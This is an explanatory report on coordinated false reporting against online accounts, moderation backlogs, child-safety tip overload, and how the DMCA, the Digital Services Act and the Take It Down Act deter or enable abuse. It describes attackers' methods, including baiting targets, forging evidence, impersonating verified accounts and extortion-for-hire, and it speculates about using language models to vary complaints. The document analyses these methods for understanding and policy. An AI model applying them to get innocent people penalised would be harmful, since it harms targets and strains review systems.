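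It seems likely that the operators did try to get Hui penalised. People writing status reports for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, but these reports also recorded disappointments. The Takaichi campaign lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, and of more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI also matched several of the user's other stories to material online, including a rare hashtag and a fake obituary for a living dissident, Jie Lijian.

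It is harder to tell whether they succeeded. X may have restricted Hui's account because of the reports, because its software flagged his replies, or for some unrelated reason. The restriction was a warning screen that visitors could click through, and the account remained active. If Hui's replies did break X's rules, the reports may have been accurate. A reviewer who sees only an insult, and not the fifty insults that provoked it, could penalise the target while applying the rule correctly. Baiting therefore avoids one of the main weaknesses of a false report, that a careful reviewer may notice the target did nothing wrong.

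### Reporting for hire

Other attackers make money from suspensions. Kayser-Bril followed a Telegram group of a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used free scripts to report an Instagram user hundreds of times in a few clicks, usually for spam, impersonation, or suicide and self-injury. A 16-year-old member said that once Instagram had suspended an account, he emailed Facebook and claimed the account was his. Facebook asked for a photo of him holding a handwritten code and, although this didn't prove he owned the account, gave it to him. He then sold it for $20 to $50.

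ProPublica investigated a more expensive service in 2023. Its seller called himself OBN and wrote that he had made about $300,000 from "banning and unbanning" pages. His customers included business rivals, jealous friends and jilted lovers. OBN advertised software for filing false reports, but he also created evidence to support them. He would change the name, photo and posts of a verified Instagram account to match the target's, then report the target as the impostor. In some cases he hacked the target's account and posted something offensive, so that Instagram would find a real violation.

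OBN then offered to restore the account for up to $5,000. Tiara Johnson, a former adult performer with 2.8 million followers, filed screenshots in court in which OBN told her someone had paid him $3,000 to ban her. She paid him another $3,000 to restore her account, but he didn't get it back. Another adult performer, Danii Banks, said losing her account cost her $300,000 in income.

More than half a dozen people told ProPublica that they lost accounts shortly after OBN threatened to report them. A Meta spokesperson admitted that OBN had sometimes succeeded for a short time, but said he more often cheated people by falsely claiming he could ban and restore accounts. Both can be true, since a seller who sometimes succeeds can also take credit for suspensions he didn't cause. When Meta banned an online marketer, Joey Hickson, for selling followers and account services, OBN taunted him about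 the company's letter before Hickson had read it. He said he had arranged the ban with fabricated complaints and could reverse it for $15,000. Meta said Hickson had broken its rules and the ban was correct. OBN evidently knew about the letter before Hickson read it, but that doesn't prove he caused the ban.

Adult performers are attractive targets because many depend on Instagram for customers and post pictures close to its limits on nudity, which makes a reviewer more likely to uphold a false report. The sellers also blackmail victims into recommending them, according to Air Mail's *Hijacking the Influencers* (2024). Emilie Rae, who has 125,000 followers, followed a seller's account after a friend promoted it, and Instagram suspended her within the hour. Some performers had paid up to $10,000 to recover their accounts. Smith Mehta, a media scholar at the University of Groningen, told Air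 Mail that the best targets are middling influencers, who have no staff and are less likely to get help from Instagram.

The best evidence that paid reporting can work comes from a lawsuit Meta filed in February 2025 against Idriss Qibaa, who ran a service called Unlocked 4 Life. According to 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, Meta alleged that Qibaa submitted fake reports and that Instagram disabled the accounts the same day, sometimes restoring them that day too. Meta has little reason to invent a story that makes its own moderation look bad. Qibaa's claims that over 200 people paid him monthly and that he made more than $600,000 a month are less reliable, because he made them on a podcast while promoting himself.

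A judge later sentenced Qibaa to three years in prison after he pleaded guilty to extortion, stalking, money laundering and sending threats (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada, *Las Vegas Man Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*). None of these offences is false reporting as such, so the sentence does not establish whether Meta's account of the reports is right.

### What creators can and cannot know

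Most people who believe mass reports brought down their account have no lawsuit or leaked message to support the claim. For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators who had been through mass reporting. Meisner treats mass reporting as harassment carried out through the platform's own tools, which leaves creators with few places to turn and can cut them off from the platform's support. The interviews are good evidence of how an attack affects someone's working life. Like Chowdhury's, they include only people who had already suffered an attack, so they cannot show how often attacks fail.

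*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cautions that interviews of this kind, including those with LGBTQ users, reveal what people believe about moderation, which may not match how the platform's system actually works. Those beliefs still help to explain how people behave. Web Foundation's *Malicious flagging*, an account of workshops on the problem, uses similarly careful wording when it asks how to protect users who "think" that mass reports are getting them censored.

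In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, who has 5.4 million followers and the largest TikTok audience of any Ethiopian creator, warned in a video that it might be his last. TikTok had removed many of his posts, and he blamed coordinated reports. In *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, Sugebo (2026) writes that other creators with no history of violations were suddenly penalised, often during a rivalry or after challenging a popular narrative. Creators also talked of a market where anyone could buy a takedown, though Sugebo says this still needs verification.

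In a response published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, TikTok said the article was based on a misunderstanding of its moderation and offered only "a few anecdotal opinions" as evidence of reporting services. TikTok said it reviews reported videos and acts on rule violations, "not the number of reports".

TikTok has a point about the evidence, which doesn't clearly show whether false reports or software errors led to the penalties. Sugebo argues that moderation software is easy to manipulate because it handles Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo badly, but software that misreads Amharic would also remove innocent Amharic videos that nobody had reported. The timing of the penalties doesn't help much either, because a creator in a public quarrel may attract both false reports from enemies and more automated scrutiny.

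Organised reporting does happen on Ethiopian TikTok, and not all of it is false. Global Voices' *The murder of a young girl in Ethiopia* (2024) describes users coordinating reports against a man who had said that the murdered girl's mother deserved to be raped. That campaign may have looked to the man much like the ones Berhane complained of.

Campaigners in Albania made a similar complaint in 2026. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution* says that attackers targeted dozens of activists and civic platforms, and that hundreds of thousands of people lost access to information about the protests. In September, the European Federation of Journalists joined other press-freedom groups in asking platforms to protect media accounts from "coordinated manipulation" (*Albania*, 2026). "Coordinated digital attacks" and "coordinated manipulation"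 could both include false reports, but they could also refer to hacking or bots.

Wrongful suspensions during a protest can also have causes other than false reporting. In October 2026 Meta took down the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for more than an hour. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a tool running on the AI model Claude had been looking up profiles and posts in rapid bursts, which Meta's automated protections flagged as bot traffic. Meta apologised. If it had not explained the suspension, the movement's supporters could reasonably have blamed their opponents.

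### Does the number of reports decide a case?

If TikTok's statement describes platforms in general, a thousand reports against an innocent post should achieve no more than one. Some attacks did fail this way. In November 2022, far-right Telegram channels organised false reports against left-wing Twitter accounts. According to The Intercept (2022), Twitter sent the journalist Vishal Singh emails saying that reported tweets broke no rules. CrimethInc, an anarchist publisher, received a similar email.

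Twitter suspended both soon afterwards anyway. Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, had publicly invited the right-wing writer Andy Ngo to send him "Antifa accounts" that deserved suspension, and CrimethInc's account disappeared within hours of Ngo's request. The publisher concluded that Musk had ordered the ban. Twitter suspended the activist Chad Loder about 90 minutes after Musk replied to Ngo, but Loder suspected the mass reports and an automated system. Twitter didn't answer The Intercept's questions. There is no good way to decide whether all three suspensions should count as successes for that reporting campaign.

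The methods of the more successful attackers also fit TikTok's statement surprisingly well. The Tanzanian network forged dates, OBN built counterfeit accounts, and the Chinese operators said they had goaded Hui into giving them something to report. They would have had little reason to do this if a large number of reports were enough. A platform that ignores the number of reports can still penalise an innocent person if a reviewer or software accepts the evidence.

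Even so, attackers still have reasons to send many reports. The statement covers how TikTok judges a video, not whether or how soon someone looks at it. Attackers can also report thirty different posts by the same person, giving the platform thirty chances to make a mistake. Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook suspended the teenagers' targets after several reports, though his evidence cannot show whether one would have been enough. Facebook told him that it had invested significantly in technology to detect coordinated or automated reporting. That suggests the company saw some harm in large numbers of reports, although these would be a nuisance to reviewers even if they never led to a wrongful penalty.

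No overall success rate is known. Calculating one would require a platform to publish how many false reports it had identified and how many of them had led to a penalty. Meta reports in *Security* that it has removed more than 200 networks since 2017, but the figure combines mass reporting with brigading, espionage and covert influence operations. Surveys have not supplied a rate either. Kayser-Bril asked 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, and 21 said that the platform had blocked or suspended them at some point, but the sample was not representative and those penalties may have had nothing to do with false reports.

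In the available cases, false reporting sometimes works, particularly when the attacker supplies evidence or the target posts close to the limits of the rules. Many of the known suspensions were temporary. Even if each report is unlikely to succeed, someone who is reported repeatedly may eventually lose their account. Kayser-Bril interviewed a Dutch teenager with over 20,000 Instagram followers, whom people had reported five or six times in two years. Each time she had kept or recovered her account. Then her username appeared in the teenagers' Telegram group. Two days after the interview her account was gone, and it was still gone two months later.

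## What happens when reviewers are flooded with reports?

Even when a platform rejects every false report, reviewers have to look at each one first while real complaints wait. A platform that falls behind may also leave more decisions to software, which also makes mistakes.

### How a small flood causes a long wait

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time between a report's arrival and the decision on it:

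$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here μ is the number of reports a team can clear in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If a team can clear 1,000 reports a day and receives 900, the average report is cleared a hundredth of a day after it arrives, or about 14 minutes. If attackers send another 95 a day, arrivals rise by about a tenth, but the average time rises twentyfold, to nearly five hours. The team then has almost no spare capacity, so the backlog from one busy hour can last for days, whereas at 900 a day the team would soon clear it.

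At 1,050 reports a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 100 days, the backlog contains 5,000 reports, and a new one waits five days if reviewers take them in the order they arrive.

The model assumes that reports arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The team is treated as a single reviewer who works around the clock and handles one report at a time in order of arrival, and nobody withdraws a report. The formula describes the queue after it has stabilised, which could take weeks at 995 reports a day. Real queues break most of these assumptions. Reviewers don't work around the clock, and organised reports arrive in bursts, so waits are often longer than the formula predicts, though merging duplicate reports shortens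 them.

Suppose a team receives 900 real reports a day and can review 1,000. If 5,000 fake reports arrive at once, the next real report would wait about five days. The backlog would take about 50 days to clear, and about 45,000 real reports would arrive during that time. Attackers can also send fewer reports that are harder to check. Twenty a day, each taking five times as long as an ordinary report, would use up all the team's spare capacity.

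### How volunteers work through a queue

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, which are called subreddits. Their moderation queue collects users' reports and posts that software has flagged or held back. For *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators in April 2025 about how they use the queue. They invited the moderators of 1,400 subreddits found through forums where moderators discuss their work, and the 110 who answered ran 408 subreddits between them. People active in such forums may be unusually committed, and the moderators' answers were not checked against data from Reddit.

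Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 worked straight through it at least some of the time. Some took the oldest items first because that seemed fairest, while others took the newest first to deal with arguments that were still going on. The choice matters most when a team cannot keep up. At 1,050 reports a day in the example above, everyone's wait keeps growing if the team takes the oldest reports first. If it takes the newest first, most people get a quick answer, but about one report in twenty never gets a decision.

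Other moderators review users' reports before software's, or the reverse. One advised newcomers to think like a firefighter and look for clusters of alarms, which probably mean a bigger fire. A false-reporting campaign also produces a cluster, so this habit, though sensible on an ordinary day, could bring the attackers' target to the front of the queue.

One moderator said the queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took less than ten minutes to clear, which is about four seconds per item when the queue is close to 150. Many decisions need more time. Over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes left the queue for more context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. A hurried moderator may skip this step and miss that a user was responding to provocation, as Hui Bo reportedly was. The survey did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from it how many more mistakes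 moderators make when they hurry.

Adding moderators helps less than one might expect because they sometimes duplicate each other's work. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had found themselves working on the same item as a colleague. Most said this was rare, but it was common in large teams, and one moderator complained that it wasted time when there was almost always a backlog.

A flood of reports also harms people whom nobody has reported. When Reddit's software holds back a post, the queue is the only place where moderators can systematically review it. If false reports fill the queue, an author whose post the software held by mistake waits longer for a moderator to release it.

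A few respondents asked for better tools against coordinated or malicious reporting, such as a way to group related reports or learn more about who sent them. Blizzard's forum moderators already have some of this information. The survey covered frustrations in general, not false reports in particular, so it gives little evidence of how common false reports are.

Some moderators have largely given up reviewing by hand. One, who ran two subreddits with millions of members each, left most of the work to software and advised others to "automate moderation away". Large companies can also leave reports unreviewed. *Child Online Safety Enforcement at Scale* (Rinehart and O'Brien-Powers, 2024) describes an activist who reported a post to Instagram for possible sexual content involving minors. Instagram replied that it had received too many reports for its team to review the post.

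False reports feature much more prominently in *‘Custodian of Online Communities’* (Tabassum, Mackey and Lerner, 2024). The researchers analysed 115 discussions, containing 2,740 comments, from two forums where Reddit moderators seek and give advice. They sampled at random from posts about hate, harassment and abuse. False reporting was among the most common attacks, along with mass downvoting, spam and abusive messages. One commenter described a surge of reports during Pride month, alleging "misinformation" or "harassment" against any post with gay or trans content. Because the researchers looked only for discussions of abuse, their sample cannot show how often an average subreddit faces such attacks.

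The moderators often could not stop an attack themselves. In 71 of the 115 discussions, someone advised them to contact Reddit's paid staff. Some commenters recommended reporting every false report to the staff, even in a large attack. Some also suggested leaving false reports in the queue as evidence, although this clogs the queue. A moderator may therefore have to choose between clearing the queue for users and keeping the evidence needed to stop the attacker.

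### When honest companies flood the police

Reviewers can be flooded with reports even when nobody is trying to overwhelm them. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year and identified more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

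Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement, NCMEC and civil society for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Police were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to tell which ones mattered. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one illegal image, with nothing in either to show which would lead nowhere and which would uncover a child suffering abuse.

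*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a hypothetical detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. The detective spends 30 minutes on one before realising that it concerns a suspect from an earlier case, whose username differed by one digit. Three more contain a meme that is illegal to share but already familiar to the police, and closing them takes 15 minutes. Another contains a file that software matched to known abuse material but that nobody at the company looked at. Some courts require a search warrant in that situation, so the detective gets one and finds that the file is the same meme.

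Evidence can be lost during such delays. Companies used to have to keep reported material for only 90 days, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes how it was often gone by the time police asked for it. The 2024 REPORT Act extended the period to a year, but it also required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, which increased the number of reports.

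Local police are also receiving more tips. Wisconsin's Department of Justice received 4,671 tips in 2021 and 19,767 in 2025. The radio station WIBC reports that an Indiana task force received 29,635 tips in 2025 and carried out 3,164 investigations, which led to nearly 500 arrests. That is roughly one investigation for every nine tips, though some investigations may have started in other ways and several tips may concern one suspect.

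At a trial in March 2026, New Mexico officials called many of Meta's tips "trash". The company's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law for the excess tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

AI companies have added a flood of their own. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure:

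| Subject of the AI-related reports | Number in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Possible abuse material in AI training data, from Amazon | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in AI training data, from other reports | more than 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from images and prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
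| Other AI-assisted exploitation, such as grooming in chats | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | more than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports contained nothing the police could act on, which leaves at most about 400,000 usable reports, roughly a quarter of the total. The true number is probably lower, since many of those also lacked detail.

According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon's software compared training data with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images and reported every match. Reports from the company's AI division rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. None concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had deliberately set its software to accept loose matches, which produced many false positives. NCMEC said it learned this only in January 2026, and that the reports had included neither the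 files nor their hashes.

The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons. For six months, journalists and legislators took Amazon's reports as evidence of a huge rise in AI-generated abuse images.

Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. It said it sent them through a separate channel so they would not "dilute" its other reports. The separate channel probably limited the delay to other cases, since NCMEC could recognise these reports as a group. But according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), child safety officials said Amazon had not disclosed where the material came from, which could hinder police in finding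 perpetrators and protecting victims. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI says that the total includes follow-up reports and that it may report the same user or content more than once, so these figures are not counts of offenders. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals do not show how many reports helped the police. NCMEC lists Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and xAI, but not OpenAI, among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place.

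### Complaints written by language models

There is little evidence that anyone is sending platforms large numbers of false complaints written by language models. The closest case is the unconfirmed claim about AI-made screenshots in the Chinese operation that OpenAI described, but the user who made that claim did not say that a model had written the complaints. The Pakistani network filed its reports in bulk with a simple browser extension.

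A language model adds little when a report takes only a click and a choice from a menu, but it could be more useful where a person has to write an explanation, as in a copyright complaint or a message to moderators. An attacker could have it describe one invented offence in a hundred ways, so that software would not recognise the complaints as duplicates and reviewers would spend time reading each one. Varying the wording could also hide connections that investigators rely on. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah note that sextortion gangs, which blackmail people over sexual images, reuse sentences in their chats, and suggest linking reports that contain the same ones. But genuine victims may also use a model to write a clearer complaint, perhaps in a second language, so rejecting machine-written text would shut out some of the people the system is meant to protect.

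### Rate limits, batching and triage

A rate limit, which caps how many reports or messages an account can send in a given time, works well against a single busy sender. One moderator in Tabassum and colleagues' study asked for such a limit after a user sent 30 abusive messages in a minute. Rate limits do much less against a group. If a platform allows each account 50 reports a day, 500 attackers can each send one report without coming near the limit, while a person who receives 500 abusive messages needs ten days to report them all.

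Limits on new accounts have similar drawbacks. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan first sent their survey invitations from a new account, but Reddit's spam filter soon hid the messages because the account was sending so many. They continued from a personal account more than two years old. An attacker with aged accounts could do the same. Tabassum and colleagues found that moderators recommended restrictions on new accounts, and one argued that a genuine newcomer can wait a week. But some moderators in the same forums were using throwaway accounts to ask for help without alerting a stalker, and a week's wait would have kept them from posting when they most needed advice.

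Batching means grouping related reports and handling them together. NCMEC's software recognises images that its staff have already labelled, which saves them from viewing the same abuse repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, only 48% were unique. Grouping can also hide differences between reports. If a company marks a file as a likely meme, NCMEC gives the report a category that American police can easily disregard. That is usually right, but an adult who sends the meme to a child may deserve investigation. In a false-reporting campaign, a reviewer who dismisses a hundred reports together may dismiss a real victim's report with them.

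Triage, or taking the most urgent cases first, can protect some people even when a team is overwhelmed. Suppose 100 of the 1,050 daily reports in the earlier example are urgent, and the team interrupts all other work to review them. By the same formula, it would decide an urgent report in under two minutes on average, while the ordinary backlog kept growing. This works only if the team can recognise urgent reports before reviewing them, and attackers can describe their own reports as urgent.

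People who cannot supply much detail may also fail to get help. More than 10% of the reports that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Federal police can see those reports, but NCMEC cannot send them to the local force that might find the child.

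## What deters false reports, and what recourse do their targets have?

People who send false reports usually lose nothing when a report fails, so they can keep trying until one succeeds. A law can change this by penalising people who lie in their complaints, and it can give targets a way to contest the result. Three laws take very different approaches. The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 covers copied material. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers all kinds of illegal content and platforms' enforcement of their own rules. The American Take It Down Act covers intimate images posted without consent, and platforms have had to comply with its removal rules since May 2026.

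| | DMCA | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the accuser supplies | Signature, contact details and a statement of good faith | Reasons, name, email address and a statement of good faith | Signature, contact details and a statement of good faith |
| How fast the platform must act | "Expeditiously" | In a timely manner | Within 48 hours |
| How the accused can respond | Counter-notice giving name, address and phone number | Free appeal, then an outside body | No procedure |
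| Penalty for false complaints | Damages, if the sender knew the claim was false | Platform stops processing the sender's notices for a time | None |

### Copyright: remove first, argue later

A platform that hosts a pirated film could owe the copyright owner damages. Section 512 of the DMCA protects the platform from that liability if it follows a procedure described in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. The owner sends a notice identifying the work and the copy. The platform removes the copy and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice calling the removal a mistake. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the owner and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued by then.

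A person who files a copyright takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. The accusation itself requires only a good-faith belief. An uploader who wants the material restored must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Platforms must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers", so someone who receives several notices can lose their account.

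Platforms seldom contest takedown notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) drew on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Four of the services said they removed everything they received a notice about. Another described rejecting a notice as "betting the company", since damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work. A forged notice may therefore succeed even if nobody believes it. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) reports that somebody used one in 2026 to briefly take down a news story about a search-marketing firm.

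Urban and colleagues also checked a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and about one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work it had supposedly copied. In a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search, 70% were seriously questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them. Without her requests, the doubtful share was 36.8%, according to a summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*.

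These figures are not rates of false reporting. Software appears to have sent every request in the web search sample, and many were doubtful only because they identified the work too vaguely or because the copy might have been fair use, meaning lawful unlicensed use for purposes such as criticism or news. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objects that the notices came from a public archive dominated by those sent to Google, so the 30% does not describe copyright complaints in general. Google helped fund the study by Urban and colleagues, who say the company had no influence on the methods or results.

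Some platforms have looked for abuse themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the House of Representatives that the blogging company Automattic had found about 10% of its notices to be formally complete but aimed at clear fair use or uncopyrightable material, or misleading about who owned the work (EFF (2020)). YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests sent through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate of attempted abuse through that form is ten times the rate for YouTube's restricted copyright tools. Several services likewise told Urban and colleagues that the best predictor of a poor notice was a first-time or occasional sender. Because a photographer reporting a first theft is also a first-time sender, a platform can use a sender's history to decide which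 notices need careful review but not which to reject.

Search engines receive so many removal requests that careful review is hard to imagine. Google Search processed more than five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Microsoft reports that Bing received requests to remove 254.7 million web addresses in the first half of 2026 and accepted 99.71% of them. If one request in 25 was badly mistaken, as in the older Google sample, about 10 million of those addresses were wrongly targeted, but Bing rejected only 728,610. This is only a rough indication of how many mistaken requests might get through, because the two services may receive requests of different quality.

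### Why targets seldom answer

Most services in Urban and colleagues' study regarded the counter-notice as having little practical use, and only one respondent received more than a handful a year. Users found the notices threatening and knew little about copyright, and a political post can lose its usefulness during a wait of ten business days. Counter-notices are more common on YouTube, where Google reports that uploaders contested over 7% of web form removals in the second half of 2023. Pirates can abuse the procedure too. One rightsholder had received seven counter-notices in two years, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the rightsholder would not sue them in those countries.

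A counter-notice also gives the complainant the uploader's name and address. For an anonymous activist such as Kigogo in Tanzania, this can be more dangerous than losing the account. One service told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed complaints against their former wives' pictures to try to get the women's current addresses. A complainant with that aim doesn't mind if the picture is restored, because the counter-notice gives him the address.

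The same service suggested that a proxy could contest the complaint on the user's behalf and reveal the user's identity only if the user lost. This would keep the complainant's right to sue while removing the easiest way to obtain an address. A complainant can still ask a federal court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. That requires a sworn declaration about the purpose of the request. An abusive former partner might sign one falsely, though doing so is riskier than filling in a web form.

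### Proving that an accuser lied

Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright can owe damages to the uploader and the platform. A recent case shows how difficult it is to prove that someone did so knowingly. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists, posted clips of city government meetings in Waltham, Massachusetts. In September 2023, the local public access station that had recorded the meetings sent YouTube three takedown notices against fifteen clips. YouTube removed them and disabled the whole channel days before a local election, according to EFF, which represents the group. YouTube restored the videos only two months later, after EFF intervened.

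On August 18, 2026, a federal court ruled against the journalists. The station's employee had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and concluded that unedited clips did not qualify. The court decided that his sincere belief was enough, even if it was unreasonable. The journalists argued that the station was trying to censor them, but the court considered the station's motive irrelevant. EFF says it will appeal. In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the law professor Eric Goldman treats the ruling as typical and most such lawsuits as futile.

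Someone who forges a publication date, as the Tanzanian network did, would find it much harder to claim good faith. But the target would have to identify the forger and sue them, possibly in another country. Any award may also be small, because section 512(f) covers only proven losses, and a volunteer news channel that disappears before an election may have lost very little money.

An artist with an online shop can at least point to lost sales. Goldman mentions an Oregon court that in September 2026 allowed such a claim to proceed over removals from Etsy and Shopify. He also describes a rare outright win from 2025, but it was against a bookseller who had filed a false counter-notice, not a false complaint. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, also by Goldman, discusses a case in which a court let a complainant seek damages merely because a counter-notice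 threatened to bring videos back. Innocent uploaders therefore also risk being sued, and they already have more reason than their accusers to fear going to court.

### The Digital Services Act: reasons, appeals and suspended accusers

European law requires much less of the accused. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account must give the user a specific explanation that covers the facts, the rule or law the user allegedly broke, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision. The platform must also say whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative, but it may name the person who sent the notice only where strictly necessary. Many of the people in earlier cases could not tell whether they had lost their accounts because of enemies or faulty software, and an honest Article 17 explanation would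 have helped them find out.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and software alone may not make them. People whose reports the platform rejected can appeal too, so the procedure serves victims of abuse as well as people facing accusations. Article 20 doesn't require the platform to lift a penalty during the appeal.

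A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. The platform pays the costs if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. But the body cannot force the platform to comply, and 90 days is a long time for someone who earns a living from the account.

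Article 22 gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and accuracy. The regulator can withdraw this status if a flagger sends too many inaccurate or poorly supported notices. This system is harder to exploit than a score based only on past reports, because an attacker would have to build a credible organisation and then risk losing its approval. Even an honest trusted flagger can make mistakes, and the platform must still judge each notice.

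Article 23 contains the main sanction for false reporters. If someone frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" notices, the platform must, after a warning, stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. The same rule applies to people who file groundless appeals.

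Like a rate limit, Article 23 works better against a persistent individual than against an organised group, whose members may each send only one false notice. Forged evidence can also keep a notice from being "manifestly unfounded", because the Act uses that term only for notices that a layperson could see were groundless without any real analysis. Article 23 covers notices alleging illegal content, and it's less clear whether a platform must also suspend someone who uses the ordinary report button to falsely claim that its own rules were broken, as the Vietnamese network did.

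Platforms must publish how many appeals they receive, how many decisions they reverse and how many people they suspend for unfounded notices. A platform that reports no suspensions may have honest users, or it may never look for dishonest ones. Small companies are exempt from most of these duties.

Reversal rates are also easy to misread. Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against copyrighted material, handled 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Disputes were rare, but uploaders who challenged a claim won more often than not (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). People with strong cases are the most likely to object, so this result does not show that most of the claims were wrong. It does suggest that many people who appeal have good reason to, and that others with good cases probably never try.

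### The Take It Down Act: 48 hours and no reply

Copyright law is a poor tool for removing intimate images. Someone who took a nude selfie usually owns the copyright and can send a takedown notice, but someone whose partner held the camera usually cannot. The Take It Down Act lets both request removal and also covers fake images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rules. A platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

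The case for such a short deadline is strong. Strangers can copy an intimate image within minutes, and the victim then has to find and report each copy. Leaving the image up does harm that a platform can't reverse, because people will have seen it, whereas the platform can restore a lawful photograph it removed by mistake. A long exchange between the victim and the poster would also give an abuser more time and perhaps another way to contact the victim.

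The chief objection is that the Act gives the accused person no way to file a counter-notice. Platforms do not have to tell that person about the removal, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request. It also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature from the person shown or their representative, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. Someone who wanted to hurt an adult performer's business could impersonate her and supply all of this.

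The penalties make it risky for a platform to investigate. Suppose that wrongly removing a lawful picture costs a platform $100 in lost goodwill, while the FTC fines it $53,088 every time it wrongly refuses a request. The platform then loses less on average by removing any picture with more than about a 0.2% chance of being covered by the Act. If the FTC caught only one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 16%, and the platform would still remove many pictures that were probably lawful.

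The FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies a week before the rules took effect. On May 20, 2026, the day after the deadline, it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that appeared not to be complying. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain if a platform missed the 48-hour limit. That month, James Strahler received the first sentence under the Act, 15 years for crimes that included sharing real and AI-made sexual images and threatening many victims (Cole, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His case arose from the Act's criminal provisions, which cover people who post images, so it doesn't show whether the removal system works.

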